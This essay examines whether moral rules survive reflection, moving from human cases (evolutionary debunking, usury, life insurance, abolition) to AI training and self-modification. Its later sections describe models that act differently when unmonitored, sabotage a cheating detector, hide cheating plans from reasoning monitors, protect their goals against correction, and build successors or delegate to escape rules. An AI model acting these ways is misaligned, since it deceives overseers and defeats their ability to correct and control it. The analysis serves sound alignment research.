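In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene gave people the story of Julie and Mark with one of two arguments defending the siblings. The weak argument was that their lovemaking added to the love in the world. The strong one was that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding causes birth defects, so that disgust is no reason to condemn a couple who use contraception. People who read the strong argument were more accepting of the act than people who read the weak one, but only if they had to think for some time before answering.

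In another experiment, the same researchers had some people first solve puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. They were then more willing to approve of harming one person to save several. Reflection can therefore weaken a moral rule, at least in judgements about imaginary strangers. But these experiments didn't test whether people would act on a new opinion or still hold it a month later.

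Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which people read moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as those of other academics and the general public, even though philosophers have spent years thinking about such cases. Someone who first reads about pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley, for example, tends to judge more harshly a person who only diverts the trolley with a switch. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so some of them may have been choosing principles to fit the judgements they had just made.

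In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to remove the effect of question order by making some participants wait before answering and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case. This didn't help, and neither did expertise on the issue. Philosophers who reported a stable opinion before the experiment were no less affected. The experiments show that a trivial change can still alter people's judgements after long reflection. They don't show that philosophers abandon their deepest convictions when the order changes, since trolley cases are difficult and the shifts were often modest.

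Reflection may also change opinions without changing conduct. In a survey of American professors that Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published in 2014, 60 per cent of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists reported eating such meat at their last evening meal, which was not reliably lower than the share among professors outside philosophy. This gap between opinion and conduct could also protect a good rule from a clever argument against it, because a philosopher who concludes that stealing is sometimes fine may still never steal.

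### Explaining a rule away

The strong argument in Paxton's experiment is an example of *evolutionary debunking*, an attempt to undermine a moral belief by explaining how it evolved. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates the idea with a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. If you learn that you took the pill, your belief might still be true by luck, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Debunkers say natural selection resembles the pill because it favoured beliefs that helped people reproduce, whether or not they were true.

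The philosopher Peter Singer and Greene, a psychologist, use this argument against the intuition that it is wrong to push the man off the bridge. They argue that our ancestors lived with violence at close quarters and so evolved an automatic emotional aversion to attacking someone by hand, but none to throwing a railway switch. Greene found that thinking about the push produced more activity in brain areas linked to emotion, while thinking about the switch produced more in areas linked to deliberate reasoning. Singer asked why it should matter morally that one way of killing was available a million years ago and the other only recently. Both conclude that people should give less weight to such prohibitions and more to saving the greatest number.

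Removing the physical contact is one way to test the explanation. In a version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, flipping a switch knocks the man off the bridge. If people objected just as strongly to this, physical contact could not be what bothers them. In a similar comparison that Greene and his colleagues reported in 2009, about 31 per cent of participants approved of pushing the man, and 63 per cent approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by remote control. Physical force therefore seems to explain much of the resistance. But more than a third of participants still objected to the trapdoor, perhaps because the plan uses the man's body to stop the trolley.

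The philosopher Selim Berker argued in 2009 that the brain scans and the evolutionary history add no real support to Greene's argument. To conclude that the intuition about pushing is unreliable, Greene has to assume that physical closeness makes no moral difference. That assumption is a moral judgement, which brain scans cannot establish, and anyone who accepts it already has a reason to treat the two cases alike. Berker also doubted that closeness separates rule-based judgements in general from judgements about outcomes. Many people object to breaking a promise or framing an innocent man, and neither involves attacking anyone by hand.

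Guy Kahane objected in 2011 that the argument proves too much. People who wanted to avoid pain and death left more descendants than people who didn't care, so selection would have made pain and death seem bad whether or not they are. But someone who wants to push the man to save five has to believe that the five deaths would be bad. If an evolutionary origin discredits the rule against pushing, it also seems to discredit the reason for breaking it.

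Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer replied in 2012 that selection should have opposed an equal concern for everyone, since helping distant strangers is a poor way to spread one's genes. They think people must therefore have reached this principle by reasoning. Their reply only partly succeeds. Concern for strangers could be a by-product of feelings that evolved among relatives and neighbours, as with the donor who sends money to Darfur. And even if people reached the idea of counting everyone equally by reasoning, that idea doesn't settle what to count, and the belief that suffering matters is still just as open to an evolutionary explanation.

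Kahane's objection is convincing against anyone who debunks moral rules but not goals. Some rules may still be open to debunking, because the intuition behind a rule may respond to something that people agree is irrelevant once they notice it. Many people have given up a moral objection to interracial marriage after recognising it as prejudice, but they could do so only by relying on other moral beliefs, such as the belief that race doesn't affect a person's worth.

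Dale and Saad point out that a debunking argument could change an AI system's values even if the argument is unsound. A system that never encountered such arguments in training might behave well until it encountered one after release. A system might also deliberately set such an argument aside during training so that it could respond as it preferred after release. They compare this to a child with a strict religious upbringing who starts to have doubts but doesn't pursue them until she lives among freethinkers. They don't expect that a capable system could be successfully trained to ignore all these arguments, and a system trained to accept all of them would quickly abandon the values its developers intended. Developers would have to teach the system to tell good arguments from bad ones, and philosophers don't agree on how to do that.

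### Two taboos that fell

Medieval Christian teaching treated any charge for a loan as the sin of usury, and in 1179 a Church council denied Christian burial to notorious usurers. Theologians nevertheless allowed a lender to claim compensation for a loss that the loan caused her. Some later accepted a more ingenious arrangement known as the triple contract. Suppose an investor puts 100 florins into a merchant's business and expects a profit of 12:

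1. She becomes the merchant's partner, which entitles her to a share of the profit.
2. She gives up 4 of the expected 12 florins, and in return the merchant insures her 100 florins against loss.
3. She sells him the remaining profit, an uncertain 8 florins, for a guaranteed 5.

Each contract was lawful on its own. Together they gave her 100 florins back plus 5 per cent, as a loan at interest would have. The theologian Johann Eck defended the arrangement in a public debate at Bologna in 1515, with support from the Fuggers, a wealthy banking family. In the 1540s John Calvin argued more directly that the Bible did not forbid all interest, though he still objected to taking it from the poor. England legalised interest of up to 10 per cent in 1545, banned it again in 1552 and allowed it again in 1571.

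Commercial interest was probably the main reason people abandoned the taboo on usury. Merchants wanted credit and bankers wanted to provide it, which gave scholars a reason to keep looking for exceptions. But the scholars' arguments also affected what replaced the taboo. They distinguished a loan to a prosperous merchant from a loan to a hungry neighbour, and many countries still limit what lenders may charge. Someone who refused to listen to any argument about usury would have kept the rule but missed a distinction worth making.

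Few people in the United States bought life insurance in the early nineteenth century. Critics thought it put a price on human life and was a way of gambling on matters that belonged to God, and some wives refused to profit from a husband's death. Sales grew rapidly from the 1840s. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer, who studied this history, accepts that city life and better business methods helped, but thinks they can't explain the change alone, because people had been unwilling to treat death as a commercial matter.

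On her account, insurers and sympathetic clergymen gave the policy a new moral meaning. A good man had once prepared for death by attending to his soul, and now he was also expected to provide for his widow and children. By 1870 the popular preacher Henry Ward Beecher was saying that the question was no longer whether a Christian might insure his life but whether he could justify not doing so. Buyers could think of the payment as care for a family, so nobody had to prove that a life has a price. Social approval seems to have mattered most, though it would have had less effect if families hadn't needed the money. Tetlock found something similar in the laboratory, where people accept a forbidden trade once somebody describes it differently.

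### A prohibition that arose

People have also come to forbid things that their ancestors allowed. For most of recorded history, slavery was legal in much of the world, and many thoughtful people defended it or took it for granted. People argued against it long before it ended. Gregory of Nyssa, a Christian bishop, condemned slaveholding in the fourth century, and in 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested to their fellow Quakers that nobody would want to be a slave himself. The Quakers set the protest aside, and those in Philadelphia did not forbid their members to own slaves until 1776.

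Britain's campaign against the slave trade grew quickly after 1787. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano described what they had suffered, which made the trade harder to ignore. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions, and many stopped eating sugar from slave plantations. Guests at tea could see that a family had given up sugar, so the boycott also showed them that the family opposed the trade. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire.

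The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery largely because slavery had become less useful to British capitalism. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that suppressing the trade cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for 60 years. Self-interest still affected the timing. In 1806 abolitionists won a partial ban on the trade by presenting it as a measure against Britain's wartime enemies. Revolts by enslaved people in the Caribbean also made slavery more dangerous to maintain.

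Argument mattered more in this case than in the other two, because the new rule went against powerful interests and followed from a principle people already accepted, that they should treat others as they would wish to be treated. The argument was much the same in 1788 as in 1688, but by then more people had heard it, and their neighbours were more likely to think badly of them if they ignored it. Philosophers who believe in objective moral truths see growing insight in such changes, while others explain them by social causes, and the history fits both views. Most people now refuse even to consider buying a person, so a rule that began in argument has become a taboo that few of them re-examine.

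### Why a reasoner might forbid itself exceptions

Reflection can also lead someone to hold a rule more strictly. In his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky considers people who seize power for the good of their tribe. They often sincerely believe that they will rule better than their predecessors, and then use their position to benefit themselves. He suggests that this pattern helped their ancestors reproduce, so feeling that one ought to take power for everyone's sake is poor evidence that one should. A person who understands this has a reason not to take power even when she has reasoned that she should.

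Some arithmetic shows how strong the reason can be. Suppose a woman considers stealing for a good cause on 10,000 occasions. Stealing would be right on 10 of them, and she recognises all 10. On the other 9,990, she wrongly approves of the theft 5 per cent of the time, or about 500 times. So only 10 of the roughly 510 thefts that seem right to her are right, or about 2 per cent. Unless a justified theft does at least 50 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, she will do better by never stealing.

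Yudkowsky argues that if she tried to allow for her bias and steal only when the case still looked good, she would be making that allowance with the same biased mind. Someone who knows that only 2 per cent of these thefts are right can easily persuade herself that hers is one of them. He adds that people who think they have outgrown their ethics nearly always want looser rules. He finds this suspicious, because people who review their rules honestly should sometimes want stricter ones. He thinks anyone who wants to reconsider a rule should do it before she is tempted to break it.

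Yudkowsky doesn't claim that such rules can cover every case. He proposes a rule against murdering an innocent person who has helped you, then recalls the 1944 sabotage of a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for the German nuclear programme. A watchman discovered the saboteurs and let them stay because they said they were hiding from the Gestapo. The saboteurs decided not to warn him, and 18 people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky says he can't condemn them. He is more confident about a rule against deceiving oneself, because people who have adopted a false belief can no longer see how it might harm them.

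Distrusting their own judgement also doesn't help people decide which rules deserve this protection. One reader pointed out that a society could just as easily teach its members never to question their leader. A person who doubts her own judgement has reason to defer to a rule only if the rule has a better record than her judgement. A rule against killing for the greater good probably does, but the ban on charging any interest on loans arguably didn't. A slaveholder who distrusted every argument for change would have kept his slaves.

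### When the reasoner becomes more reliable

This justification weakens as judgement improves. If the woman in the example wrongly approved of only one theft in 10,000, she would make about one mistake for every 10 justified thefts. Never stealing would then be the better policy only if a mistaken theft did more than 10 times as much harm as a justified one did good. That seems unlikely for petty theft, so a very reliable reasoner would have little reason to keep the rule on these grounds. It is quite plausible for seizing control of a country, because a mistake could be impossible to undo. The rules that survive would mostly concern acts with very large or irreversible consequences.

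Better reasoning also doesn't remove every source of error, because a system that calculates perfectly but has the wrong goal will reach the wrong conclusion every time. Yudkowsky imagined an unfinished AI system with a rule to shut itself down if it decides that it should deceive its programmers. That decision would suggest that something had gone wrong with its goals. The shutdown would have to be automatic, because a system with faulty goals that reconsidered first would probably decide to keep running. He thought such a rule should be possible but admitted that he had not worked out the mathematics.

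The reasoner also has to know that it has improved. People who overestimate their judgement feel about as confident as people who estimate it correctly, so the reasoner can't rely on confidence to decide whether it still needs the rule. A record of past decisions that somebody else has checked would be better evidence, but only for decisions like the ones in the record. A system that had made thousands of correct medical diagnoses would still have very little evidence about whether it could trust itself to take over a hospital.

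## How gradient training differs from natural selection and from childhood

An AI system that re-examines its rules will do so with whatever motives its training gave it. People who re-examine theirs start from feelings that selection built and that childhood attached to particular rules. The inference from people to AI therefore requires gradient training to resemble these older processes in the respects that produced human rule-keeping. The three processes differ on most of the obvious points:

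| | Natural selection | Childhood | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which build a brain that can learn | Connections in one child's brain | The adjustable numbers in a network |
| How often feedback comes | About once a generation | Almost constantly | After every batch of text or tasks |
| What the grader can see | Nothing; only surviving descendants count | Parents see behaviour and expressions, and the child's own brain also reacts to her thoughts | Mostly the model's outputs, sometimes its written reasoning |
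| Who chooses the target | Nobody | Parents and others choose the lessons, but genes fix the inborn rewards | Developers |
| Whether success depends on trust | Often, because people choose their partners | Yes, among family and friends | Only if the grading rewards it |

The last row matters a great deal for constraints. Many explanations of why people keep rules to their own disadvantage depend on other people deciding whom to trust, but a language model doesn't have to win anyone's trust to get its next training task.

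### Two levels of learning

Pope argues that natural selection shaped people only indirectly. People learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn is lost when they die. Selection slightly changes which genes are common, and the next generation starts learning from scratch. If a brain changes itself just twice a second, it does so about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while selection takes a single step. Developers, by contrast, directly adjust the network they intend to use, and they can step in when it learns the wrong thing.

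A modern person's brain has learned from modern surroundings since birth, so Pope regards ancestral and modern humans as the products of separate training runs on different data. Developers worry about a different case, in which a single trained system changes its behaviour when its surroundings change. This difference affects what contraception can tell us about AI, because pessimists treat ancestral life as the training and modern life as the release, after which the trained system behaved differently.

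Pope explains the sudden rise in human ability similarly. Once people could teach their children through culture, they kept some of the learning that death had previously wiped out. He calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers have no comparable amount of lost learning to recover, so he sees no reason to expect AI systems to repeat the human leap. He compares the pessimists to engineers who study a company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and then worry that their own cars will explode too.

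*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this argument proves too much. If civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness throughout, everyone would have found that reassuring about AI. The essay concludes that what actually happened must be at least slightly worrying. It also uses the idea of separate training runs against Pope. If a mind's values depend heavily on the data and conditions it learned from, developers who keep training more capable systems on new data should expect the systems' values to keep changing.

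Pope thinks AI abilities could rise quickly if AI systems start doing AI research or gathering their own training data. He expects safety methods to keep working if this happens, because they already work across many changes in how developers build language models. He still wants researchers to measure how well they work across such changes. His critic answers that those changes all involved models of roughly similar ability, and that pessimists expect the methods to fail at much higher levels of ability.

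Pope has the better argument about contraception, but it removes a reason for pessimism without providing much evidence that rules will last. If evolution is a poor guide to AI training, optimists also can't use the evolutionary advantages of honesty to argue that training will produce honest systems.

### Why a small genome may have favoured honesty

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient training differs from natural selection, but they think the difference makes human-like honesty less likely in AI. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the human genome has about three billion bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. It argues that this was too little space for selection to pass on a complete guide to when lying is safe. People also had to look honest in many situations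 before they were clever enough to work out which lies would succeed, and genes that made them care about honesty were a simple way to make them look honest.

Gradient training can adjust billions or even trillions of numbers after each batch, far more than natural selection has to work with. Yudkowsky and Soares think this lets a network store a huge number of separate patterns of conversation. It might therefore learn to be truthful in one kind of situation and deceptive in another, with much less pressure to find a single motive that covers both. They add that a system can learn to predict what friendly people say without being friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

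The argument is plausible, but a child's brain also has room for many separate habits, and most children still acquire some general reluctance to lie, so storage space alone can't explain the difference. If a small genome matters, it must do so by building simple inborn feelings that guide everything a child learns, which brings the argument close to Byrnes's. Yudkowsky and Soares also grant that gradient training has some preference for simple solutions. Researchers can test how far a network keeps its habits separate.

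### What fitness measures

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI alignment, disputes the premise that evolution optimised people for genetic fitness. He uses the example of peppered moths in England, most of which were light until soot darkened the industrial cities. Dark moths then became common there because birds had more trouble spotting them, and light ones became common again when the air cleared. Biologists can calculate the fitness of each type at every stage, but in Sotala's view that number only measures how strongly conditions favour a trait, and the favoured trait changed as conditions did.

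He makes the same point with an imaginary breeder who likes light moths and lets more of them breed. In his calculation, each copy of the light-colouring gene leaves 45 copies and each copy of the dark-colouring gene leaves 32.5. The light-colouring gene is fitter, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness when she wanted light moths.

Sotala thinks we should ask whether people still want what selection favoured in their ancestors, such as having and raising children, and most people do. Hunter-gatherers limited family size long before modern contraception, sometimes by killing infants, so people have always weighed children against other things. He tentatively concludes that a system trained only to care about human values might keep doing so more dependably than people keep their evolved desires, because it would have fewer competing desires.

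One commenter replied that the traits weren't arbitrary. Dark moths spread in sooty cities because they survived and reproduced better there, so it is reasonable to say that selection was optimising for survival and reproduction. The commenter also pointed out that a desire can stay the same while its consequences change. For example, a system that wants something other than to please people may please them because they can switch it off, and stop once they can't. Sotala accepted that a trained desire can stop serving its original purpose in new circumstances. He rejected only the stronger claim that human history shows the result will be disastrous.

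His way of looking at selection is useful even if the commenter is right about the moths, because it focuses on the exact trait a process favours. A developer who penalises rule-breaking wants to favour rule-keeping, but the penalties might instead favour not getting caught.

### Foxes bred to be tame

Breeders can choose which trait to favour, and an experiment with foxes shows how much this can achieve. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark form of red fox farmed for fur, for tameness alone. He worked with Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the project. Experimenters tested each pup by offering it food while trying to stroke it, and let only a small share of the foxes, the tamest, breed. They did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any change would come from the genes.

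Trut reported in 1999 that 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation belonged to the tamest class, which whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. The figure was 35 per cent in the twentieth generation and 70 to 80 per cent by the time she wrote. The researchers also bred a separate line for aggression, and pups from that line grew up aggressive even when tame mothers raised them.

Some of the tame foxes had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, which Belyaev's team took to be by-products of selecting for tameness. Kathryn Lord and her colleagues challenged this in a 2020 article. The foxes' ancestors came from Canadian fur farms, where people had bred foxes since the nineteenth century, and some farm foxes already had white patches and were friendly to people. Trut and others replied that the unusual features became more common in the tame line. The dispute is mainly about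 the by-products and what the foxes were like before the experiment, and there is little doubt that the selected foxes became much tamer.

The fox experiment supports the reliability claim for a simple trait and a target that never changed. But tameness isn't a constraint, since nobody offered the foxes a reward for biting. The experimenters also judged each fox while standing in front of it. That worked because a fox doesn't understand that it is being tested, whereas a capable AI system might.

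Developers have more control over rewards than parents do. A child may enjoy bullying or get away with a useful lie, and her parents can't switch off the pleasure, as *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out. Developers can decide not to reward such behaviour. However, the same essay says that some models go along with users' delusions because developers also want people to enjoy using the product. Competition may limit developers' choices further. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, discuss Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI systems will undergo natural selection, which would give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. If companies keep whichever systems get the most done, nobody is choosing which traits to select for.

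### A rule that training checks half the time

Even a well-chosen target can favour the wrong policy if the grader checks only some of what happens. Suppose a system gains 1 point whenever it breaks a rule. Developers monitor half of its training episodes, and in those episodes each breach has a 50 per cent chance of a 5-point penalty. Breaking the rule is therefore worth an average of 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5 points in a monitored episode and 1 point in an unmonitored one.

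| Policy | Average score per episode |
|---|---|
| Always keep the rule | 0 |
| Always break the rule | −0.25 |
| Break it only when unmonitored | 0.5 |

If the system can't tell which episodes developers are monitoring, it does best to keep the rule. But if some cue marks the monitored episodes, training favours breaking the rule whenever the cue is absent. A harsher penalty doesn't help, because a system that never breaks the rule in monitored episodes is never penalised. Even with a penalty of 500 points, the conditional policy would average 0.5.

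Hiding the cue does help. Suppose the system predicts correctly with probability *a* whether an episode is monitored, and breaks the rule only when it predicts no monitoring. Its average score is then 1.25*a* − 0.75, which is positive only if *a* exceeds 0.6. Heavier penalties help here because the system now sometimes incurs them. With a penalty of 20 points, it would have to predict correctly more than 90 per cent of the time for its average score to be positive. Both protections weaken as the system gets better at recognising tests.

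Human partners can apply a different kind of pressure, because they judge a person's character before they deal with her. Suppose each episode now begins with a partner deciding whether to deal with the system, which gets 2 points from an honest deal. A system that always keeps the rule earns 2 points per episode, provided that partners never misjudge it. A system that breaks the rule when unmonitored earns 2.5 if nobody suspects anything. But if partners recognise this policy and refuse to deal one time in five, it earns 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, the same as always keeping the rule. As in the trust game, anyone judged to have a bad character loses whole deals, including those in which cheating would have been safe.

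Developers can partly imitate this by studying a model over many tests before deciding whether to release it. But that selects among finished models, while training responds to each episode's score.

The example shows which policy earns the most points, but training may never find that policy. A system that always keeps the rule never gets the points that would teach it to break the rule, like the child who never grabs a toy after the scolding stops. Training in one situation can also affect behavior in others. Pope expects that training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations, so penalties in monitored episodes might also make it keep the rule in unmonitored ones. Recent experiments have begun to measure how much they do.

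### When cheating scores well

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. They first made sure that a model knew tricks for making code appear to pass tests, for instance by training it on documents that described them. They then trained it on programming tasks from the company's own production training where such tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. For example, it pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting cheating, it tried to make the program less effective 12 per cent of the time.

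Ordinary safety training based on conversations then made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when it carried out tasks on its own. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this from a network that can store separate patterns for separate situations. The result also resembles the conditional policy in the example, except that the model's behavior depended on the type of task rather than on whether a monitor was present.

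When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it still cheated, but its misbehaviour elsewhere largely disappeared. The rewards were the same, so the difference must have come from how the model interpreted the cheating.

The experiment is good evidence that rewarding one kind of rule-breaking can make a model less likely to follow other rules. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers chose tasks that were easy to cheat on and taught the model how to cheat.

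Letting the grader see a model's reasoning can also backfire. Earlier in 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Under strong enough pressure, the model learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning and kept cheating. This supports Byrnes's worry that penalising signs of scheming would teach a system to hide its thoughts.

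METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has also reported that leading models cheated in its evaluations by reward hacking.

These cases show that current methods don't dependably produce constraints, but they don't establish that rewarding results wore away rules the models had once kept. The models may never have acquired the rules firmly, or may have misunderstood where the limits were. To find out, researchers would have to test the same model before and after training it to get results, using situations it couldn't recognise as tests.

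### Moral patterns learned from human text

There is also evidence that language models absorb human morality from what people have written. In 2023 Danica Dillion and her colleagues compared ratings of 464 moral scenarios by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. However, this mainly tests moral knowledge, which many psychopaths also have.

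Stronger evidence comes from how training on one subject affects a model's behaviour on others. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model they trained to write insecure code also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human text, and later training brings out the character that best fits the new examples. Someone who secretly writes dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways, so the model takes on those traits too.

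Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They began with a small language model trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe responses to more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. They wrote four sets of principles. Three came from traditions in moral philosophy: judging acts by their consequences, following duties, and cultivating virtues such as honesty. The fourth required the model to be subordinate to humans. For each set, they had a larger model use the principles to criticise and rewrite answers to harmful requests, then trained the small model on the rewritten answers.

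Some versions learned from only one kind of request, such as requests for help with harassment, but still became much safer across a wide range of other subjects. Even the least successful of these gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original model.

The models also seemed to pick up the moral outlook behind the answers. Del Pinal and colleagues asked them whether they endorsed 360 statements about ethics that they had not seen in training. Models trained on duty-based answers tended to endorse following moral rules whatever the consequences, while those trained on answers about consequences tended not to. The effect was less clear for the subordinate models, partly because one of them hedged so much. The original model already agreed with many statements about virtue, which made the virtue case a weaker test.

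These results suggest that a network does more than store a separate habit for each situation. A few hundred answers about harassment could hardly have taught a model a position on duty, so it must have drawn on connections it had learned from human text. This gives it an advantage over a system that starts from nothing, and makes it something like a child who already understands many moral ideas before anyone corrects her. These connections also make the choice of principles important, because the set that was safest when training covered many subjects was not always the safest when it covered only one.

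The models learned by copying approved answers, and nobody rewarded them for getting results. Breaking the rules they endorsed would also have earned them nothing. Human participants often fall short of their stated values when money is at stake, and a model may do the same when it can earn a higher score. A closer test would take the model that endorses following moral rules whatever the consequences, train it on tasks where breaking a rule raises its score, and measure how long it keeps the rule.

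## What changes when the rule-keeper can edit itself or has no equals

An AI system can lose a rule through further training. It might also delete the rule if it can change its own code, or break the rule if nobody can stop it. No person has been fully in either of these last two positions, so the human evidence on the stability claim comes from milder situations, such as handing a morally questionable task to someone else or dealing with someone too weak to object.

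### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that almost any sufficiently capable AI system would protect its goals. His example is a chess-playing robot. Improving its own learning would make it play better from then on, so it has a strong reason to rewrite itself. But a rewrite that accidentally changed its goals would do lasting damage by its present standards. The robot would therefore study its own workings, spell out its goals and guard them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot would resist anyone who tried to make it also play checkers, because it would then play less chess.

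In a few cases, a system might have reason to change its own goals. It might give itself a desire for revenge and reveal it to a rival, which would deter attacks as Frank thinks anger does. A very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a company's products, and a system that has lost a war might accept new goals to avoid destruction. In all three cases the system changes because of what others can do to it or for it, so a system without equals would rarely have such reasons.

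As with Turner's argument about bananas, this protects a constraint less than a goal, because a system that only refuses to lie loses nothing by its own standards if it stops refusing tomorrow. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes considers an agent that has two goals and could achieve more of one by erasing the other. He tentatively expects it to keep both and divide its time between them. Each goal gives the agent a reason not to erase it, which a bare prohibition on lying doesn't do because it rules out only lies.

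### Deleting a rule or building a successor without it

Suppose an AI system raises money for a famine charity. Its goal is to feed as many people as possible, and it has a rule against lying to donors. Honest appeals bring in $1 million a year, and false ones would bring in $1.5 million. Deleting the rule would therefore be worth an extra $500,000 a year to the goal, and so would building a second fundraising system that lies. Neither step is itself a lie, so whether the rule forbids them depends on its exact wording:

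| What the system has learned | Lying to a donor | Deleting the rule | Building a successor that lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't lie now | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Don't lie now or do anything that will lead you to lie later | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Don't lie, and don't take any step that will lead you or anything you build to lie | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Make the number of lies in the world as small as possible | Allowed if it prevents more lies | Allowed if it leads to fewer lies | Allowed if it leads to fewer lies |

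Under the narrowest rule, the system's goal gives it a reason to delete the rule, and it has no reason not to. A system that also cares about its own future lies would refuse to delete the rule, but it could still build another system that lies. Omohundro describes a similar loophole. He imagines developers who try to stop a system from improving itself by making it feel revulsion at changing its own code. He expects the system to look for a way around this, perhaps by building "proxy agents" to do the improved computations for it. His warning applies well to a rule that covers only the system's own code, but a system whose rule also covered what it builds would find creating the proxy just as repellent.

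The wider rule faces D'Alessandro's problem about small risks, since any assistant that the system builds has some chance of lying, and the risks accumulate if the system accepts them each time. Suppose each system accepts a 1 per cent chance that its successor will lack the rule, and a successor without the rule never restores it. After 69 generations, the chance that the rule has survived is 0.99⁶⁹, or about half. Children also fail to pick up some of their parents' rules, but they learn from many other people, while an AI system might design its successor alone.

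Turning the rule against lying into a goal of reducing lies would give the system a reason to protect the rule, but also a reason to resist developers who wanted to correct a mistake in its idea of honesty. A rule that covers only the system's own actions avoids this problem, because it can forbid the system from deleting the rule without requiring it to stop its developers from doing so.

In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky proposes that an unfinished AI system should shut down if it decides to deceive its programmers. The system would have some reason to keep this rule when it revised its own code, because it knows that its goals are incomplete. Someone might also design a system that had no wish to escape its rules, just as an honest accountant doesn't usually look for a dishonest one to do her books. But a developer would need to know whether training had taught a narrow rule against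 deceiving people or a wide one that also forbids creating a system that would deceive them, including by editing itself. The two would look the same until the system had a chance to edit itself or build something.

### How people get around their own rules

People can't delete a moral rule, but they can stop it from restraining them. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), the psychologist Albert Bandura argues that moral standards restrain people only when something activates them, and that people can prevent this in many ways. According to *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002), they may call a harmful act honourable, give it a harmless name or compare it with something worse. They may also pass responsibility to others, play down the damage, blame the victims or dehumanise them. A man who excuses a massacre in these ways may still be scrupulously honest with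 his friends.

In a 1975 experiment, Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson had students choose the strength of electric shocks for people who had supposedly made bad decisions. Nobody actually received a shock. The students chose stronger shocks for a group they had overheard someone describe as "animalistic", and also when they shared responsibility with other supervisors. A stranger's brief remark weakened the students' restraint without changing their general views about hurting people.

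People who have disengaged from a moral rule can feel guilt again when they see the victims or hear a plainer description of the act. If a system had deleted its rule, these reminders would have no rule to act on. But people sometimes alter themselves to make a rule stronger. Some people with a drinking problem take disulfiram, a drug that makes them ill if they drink alcohol. It tends to work best when someone else watches them take it, because otherwise they can stop taking it and then drink.

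### Handing the decision to someone else

Delegation is the closest human equivalent to building a successor. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied it in *Shifting the Blame* with groups of four students in Zurich. One student, the dictator, could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for each person, or unfairly, with 9 each for himself and a second student and 1 each for the other two. In some versions, he could also let the second student choose, who gained just as much from the unfair division. One of the other two students could then give up a point to take up to 7 points away from the others.

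Dictators who chose the unfair division themselves lost 4.27 points on average. When they delegated and the second student chose the unfair division, the dictators lost only 1.31 points and the second student lost 3.96. Delegating also earned dictators the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair division and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. When the game included punishment, 56 per cent of dictators delegated, compared with only 17 per cent when it did not.

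The low figure without punishment suggests that these students delegated mostly to avoid punishment and much less to spare their consciences. When nobody could punish them, 66 per cent took the unfair division themselves. An AI system that acted to avoid punishment by its overseers might similarly use another system to do something forbidden, but without overseers it wouldn't need to delegate.

People can blame an intermediary even when that person had no power to prevent an unfair outcome. In *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, Oexl and Grossman (2013) found that dictators escaped some punishment by delegating to someone who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. But using an intermediary doesn't always reduce the dictator's punishment. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame*, a spokesperson sometimes announced the dictator's decision. When that happened and there was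 room to shift blame, recipients punished both the dictator and the spokesperson more for unfair divisions.

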